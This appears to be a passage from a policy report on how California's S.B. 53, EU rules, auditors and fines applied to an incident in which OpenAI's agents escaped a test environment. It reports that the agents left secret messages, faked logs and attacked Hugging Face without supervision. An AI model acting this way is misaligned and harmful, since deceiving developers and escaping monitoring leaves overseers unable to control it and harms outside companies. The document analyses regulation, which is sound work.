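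California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, did not think OpenAI had to file one. One of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and there was no sign of any of these. Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, could still have applied.

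In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the elements of that definition and found each one uncertain. The table applies the same elements to what was known by September.

| What the law requires | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents escaped the test environment, left secret messages and faked logs | Probably |
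| This was outside a test designed to provoke such behavior | OpenAI was testing hacking ability | Probably |
| The deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a real company without supervision, but did limited damage | Disputed |

KQED reads the second element differently, writing that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, which excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. On the first element, Arnold and Llerena noted in July that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs are good evidence that some had, but METR and Redwood published their findings after the state official had testified.

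The third element is the hardest. The statute defines catastrophic risk partly by a model's conduct, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both. They caused nowhere near the amount of harm in the definition, but the deception category requires only a materially higher risk of such harm. OpenAI could reasonably reply that stealing test answers is far from mass harm, but the case for a report was still stronger than the official implied.

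According to IT之家, McCandlish gave another reason why the law did not apply, saying that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules. If neither model exceeded the threshold, OpenAI had no duty to report, whatever the models did. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, and the state officials Mission Local quoted did not cite the threshold as a reason.

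Even a compulsory report would have given the state little information. It has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would also need to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. The public would not have seen the report, because the law exempts it from public records requests.

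Lawmakers chose this narrow definition. According to a California Assembly analysis, an amendment to S.B. 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 53 and the vetoed S.B. 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack. That is plausible but uncertain, because S.B. 1047 used the same compute threshold and also required an incident to increase the risk of critical harm.

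OpenAI asked California to strengthen S.B. 53 that August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Constantin writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that OpenAI had opposed the law, although the company was not among the bill's registered opponents.

### The same attack under European rules

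The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The Hugging Face attack does not clearly fit any of these. Nobody was hurt, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The break-in might count as serious harm to property, but the damage seems to have been limited. The strongest argument for including the attack may concern fundamental rights, which under EU law include data protection. But KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the attackers had taken customers' or partners' data.

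The EU's voluntary Code of Practice fits the facts much better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI had signed it. But breaking the code alone cannot lead to a fine, so OpenAI could argue that it had at most broken a voluntary promise. One of the models was also unreleased, which is another possible ground for dispute.

The timing would have made a penalty difficult too. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities may have included the AI Office.

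### Holding a company to its own framework

A company can comply with the incident rules and still break S.B. 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of such a failure in February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI disputes the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

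GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said its framework required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that its tests had not found this autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute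 tests.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This last point seems right, because a promise constrains a company little if the company can decide what it means in the same document that announces a release.

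The statute may give OpenAI less protection than its defense suggests. It exempts false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but not a company's failure to follow its framework. If the case reached court, OpenAI might therefore have to show that its reading was correct, not just reasonable. A judge could still consider good faith when setting the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

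A second allegation followed the Hugging Face attack. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), outside experts argued that the models appeared to have reached "critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's framework. They pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown software flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating, but called the incident unprecedented and an important moment for AI safety.

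California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the attack. His office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the February complaint, and neither allegation has led to a publicly known penalty. Even if OpenAI did not have to report the attack, the attack might still have broken the law, because the duty to follow a framework is separate from the duty to report. But that duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the attorney general may first have to establish how much computing OpenAI used.

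Companies can also change their frameworks, and the statute leaves unclear which version applies during the 30 days they have to publish a change. On a literal reading, a company could drop a safeguard on June 1, release a model without it on June 2 and publish the change on July 1. A court might well reject that reading, since the company would have broken the only version the public could read. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that makes a change effective only after publication.

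Redactions also complicate enforcement. A company may remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than the voluntary practice because investigators know that a complete copy should exist, but the company does not have to send that copy to the state when it publishes.

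### Auditors and the limits companies set for them

METR's recent work at OpenAI and Anthropic shows what an outside evaluator can do without a legal right of access. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it let the investigators of the Hugging Face attack examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore describe in detail what the AI agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI's staff had responded properly.

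Anthropic set different limits for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

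Anthropic's concern may be genuine, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help competitors. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see. A regulator with a right to the full report could check that judgment without revealing the details to competitors.

Illinois has gone furthest toward a legal right to outside checking. Its S.B. 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, provides for yearly audits. California followed on September 9 with two laws about auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

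The California laws cover who can be an auditor and how auditors should behave, but they do not by themselves require frontier labs to hire one. A registry is still useful because a company that must hire an auditor could otherwise choose an agreeable one with little expertise. But Illinois will probably need qualified auditors well before California's registry opens.

Auditors will find it difficult to stay independent with so few customers. If five labs each pay an audit firm $10 million a year and one leaves, the firm loses a fifth of its income. A state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies, or by having companies pay into a common fund for audits. It could also prohibit companies from limiting which dates and decisions an auditor examines, which would have made a large difference in the OpenAI investigation.

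### What employees can report

Employees may know about a breach long before an auditor arrives. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments to S.B. 53 for narrowing which employees qualify for protection. An engineer who notices a dangerous practice but does not work on safety risks does not get the law's special protections.

S.B. 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report a violation of the act, so "illusion" is too strong. They lack the special protection for reporting a serious danger that may not break any law. For staff who do qualify, the whistleblower rules are broader than the rest of S.B. 53 in that they cover dangers from all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the training threshold of 10^26 operations.

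S.B. 53's special protections do not cover reports to journalists. They would not have covered the OpenAI employees' report to Reuters, which made the German wiki incident public, even if those employees worked on safety. In Europe, the AI Office has opened whistleblower and complaint tools, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models.

### What a breach costs

California's maximum penalty is small for a large AI company. The table compares the largest fines for a company at S.B. 53's revenue threshold with those for a hypothetical company that earns $20 billion a year.

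| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |

The larger company would earn enough to pay California's fine in about 26 minutes. Suppose it expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a year, or 5 percent of its revenue. Delaying the release by a week to finish a safety test would cost it about $19 million, far more than a single fine for skipping the test. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would outweigh that cost if the company thought it had a reasonable chance of being caught.

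California's fines could add up if one decision led to several violations. A company that skipped a promised test and then claimed to have followed its framework might have committed two. But the statute does not specify how to count violations, and it has no daily fine like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

Besides leading to a fine, a lawsuit by the attorney general could force a company to hand over internal records, alarm its customers and help people who sue it later. Public comparison may also put pressure on companies. American factories cut their greenhouse gas emissions after the EPA began publishing their figures, although the program set no penalty for high emissions. But the EPA published comparable figures for thousands of sites, whereas S.B. 53 keeps its incident reports confidential, so AI companies have less reason to fear looking worse than their competitors.

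### Whether regulators have the people to use their powers

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Just before that date, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 people. CSIS's estimates in May implied that about 18 models were above the EU's compute threshold, so the unit would have roughly two people per model.

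The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then but now expects companies to have their documents ready. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most powerful models had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risks. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

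Three weeks is a quick start for a new regulator, but requesting information is the easiest power to use. It will take longer to learn whether the office can evaluate a frontier model well enough to challenge a company's own results, and whether it would impose a large fine on an American developer.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but only the attorney general can sue. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with S.B. 53. It is a poor sign that a leading legislator could not tell after seven months, though her remark is not evidence of a breach.

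Reason Foundation worries that the regular summaries of risk from internal use will become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. Whether that happens will depend on who reads them. Arnold and Llerena propose giving state agencies investigative powers and some authority to write detailed rules, so officials could ask follow-up questions and adjust what companies must report. They also want states to share more information with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security.

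### The case for starting with modest duties

A weak law may still be worth having if it helps lawmakers write a better one. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. S.B. 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies, which is why Ziosi calls it a "critical first step". Ziosi's coauthors include people who have since joined Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services.

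A modest law can also be defended on political grounds. Wiener told KQED that the aim was a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed the more demanding S.B. 1047. Legislators can at least amend a modest law once it has passed. The law has also given outsiders definite commitments to test. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI in February of breaking the law only because S.B. 53 had made the company's framework binding.

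A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that S.B. 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Much of the evidence that influenced lawmakers in 2026 came from outside S.B. 53's reporting process, including Hugging Face's own announcement, the companies' voluntary accounts and METR's investigation. Governor Newsom cited "recent incidents" when he signed the two auditor laws in September, but S.B. 53 had not required companies to report the best-known ones.

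The first evidence produced under the law should appear by January 2027, when the Department of Technology's recommendations are due and the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general begin yearly summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may contain little detail. But if the first incident summary lists no critical safety incidents for a year in which AI models repeatedly broke into real companies, that would be strong evidence that the law defines such incidents too narrowly.

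Arnold and Llerena argue that because the existing reports are so short, the law could require them for a much wider range of events, including unexpected behavior and security failures that have not yet hurt anyone. This would produce more evidence while keeping the duties modest. Legislators could keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to send California a few paragraphs about the Hugging Face attack, and officials could have started asking questions without first proving that the models had been deceptive.
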